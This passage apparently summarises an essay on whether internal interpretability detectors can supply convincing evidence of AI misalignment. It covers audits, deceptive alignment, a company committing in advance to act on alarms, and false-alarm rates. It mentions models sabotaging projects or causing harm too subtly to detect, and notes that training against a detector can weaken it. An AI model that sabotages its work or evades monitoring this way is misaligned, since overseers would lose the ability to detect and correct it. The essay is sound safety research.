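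This is a claim about persuasion, so it could be true even if the detector is right. It fits the lesson from certifying algorithms that the user has to understand why the witness proves the answer. A recording of a model sabotaging a project is easy to understand, but to accept a high reading on a probe, people have to trust the probe, its training data and the people who validated it.

Redwood Research still sees several uses for internal methods. They could help auditors find an input on which the model does something plainly bad, provided the auditors don't search so hard that they would find one for any model. They could also support one interpretation of bad behaviour over another, which is the aim of the Mythos 5 analysis. If employees believe the detector's results, they could take extra precautions. Researchers could also use the detector to develop ways of removing misalignment,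 although training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable.

The case for relying on internal evidence is strongest for deceptive alignment. If auditors wait for bad behaviour, the first clear evidence may be the harm they wanted to prevent. The essay accepts that once a model's actions are too subtle for people to understand even with help, the model could do harm without leaving evidence that would convince anybody.

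The essay also allows a middle position, in which internal evidence could be enough if it has fairly direct behavioural support, for instance if researchers can read a model's malign reasoning and use it to predict what the model does. People came to trust thermometers in a similar way, after a long record of readings that they could check. If a detector had correctly predicted surprising behaviour in many models, people might eventually trust its results for a model that hasn't misbehaved yet.

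The essay mentions that a company could also use internal evidence by deciding beforehand what it will do if a detector raises an alarm. The company would then have to decide how many false alarms it can tolerate. In the earlier example of a detector applied to mostly harmless models, a company that promised to withdraw every flagged model would withdraw about five harmless ones for each misaligned one.
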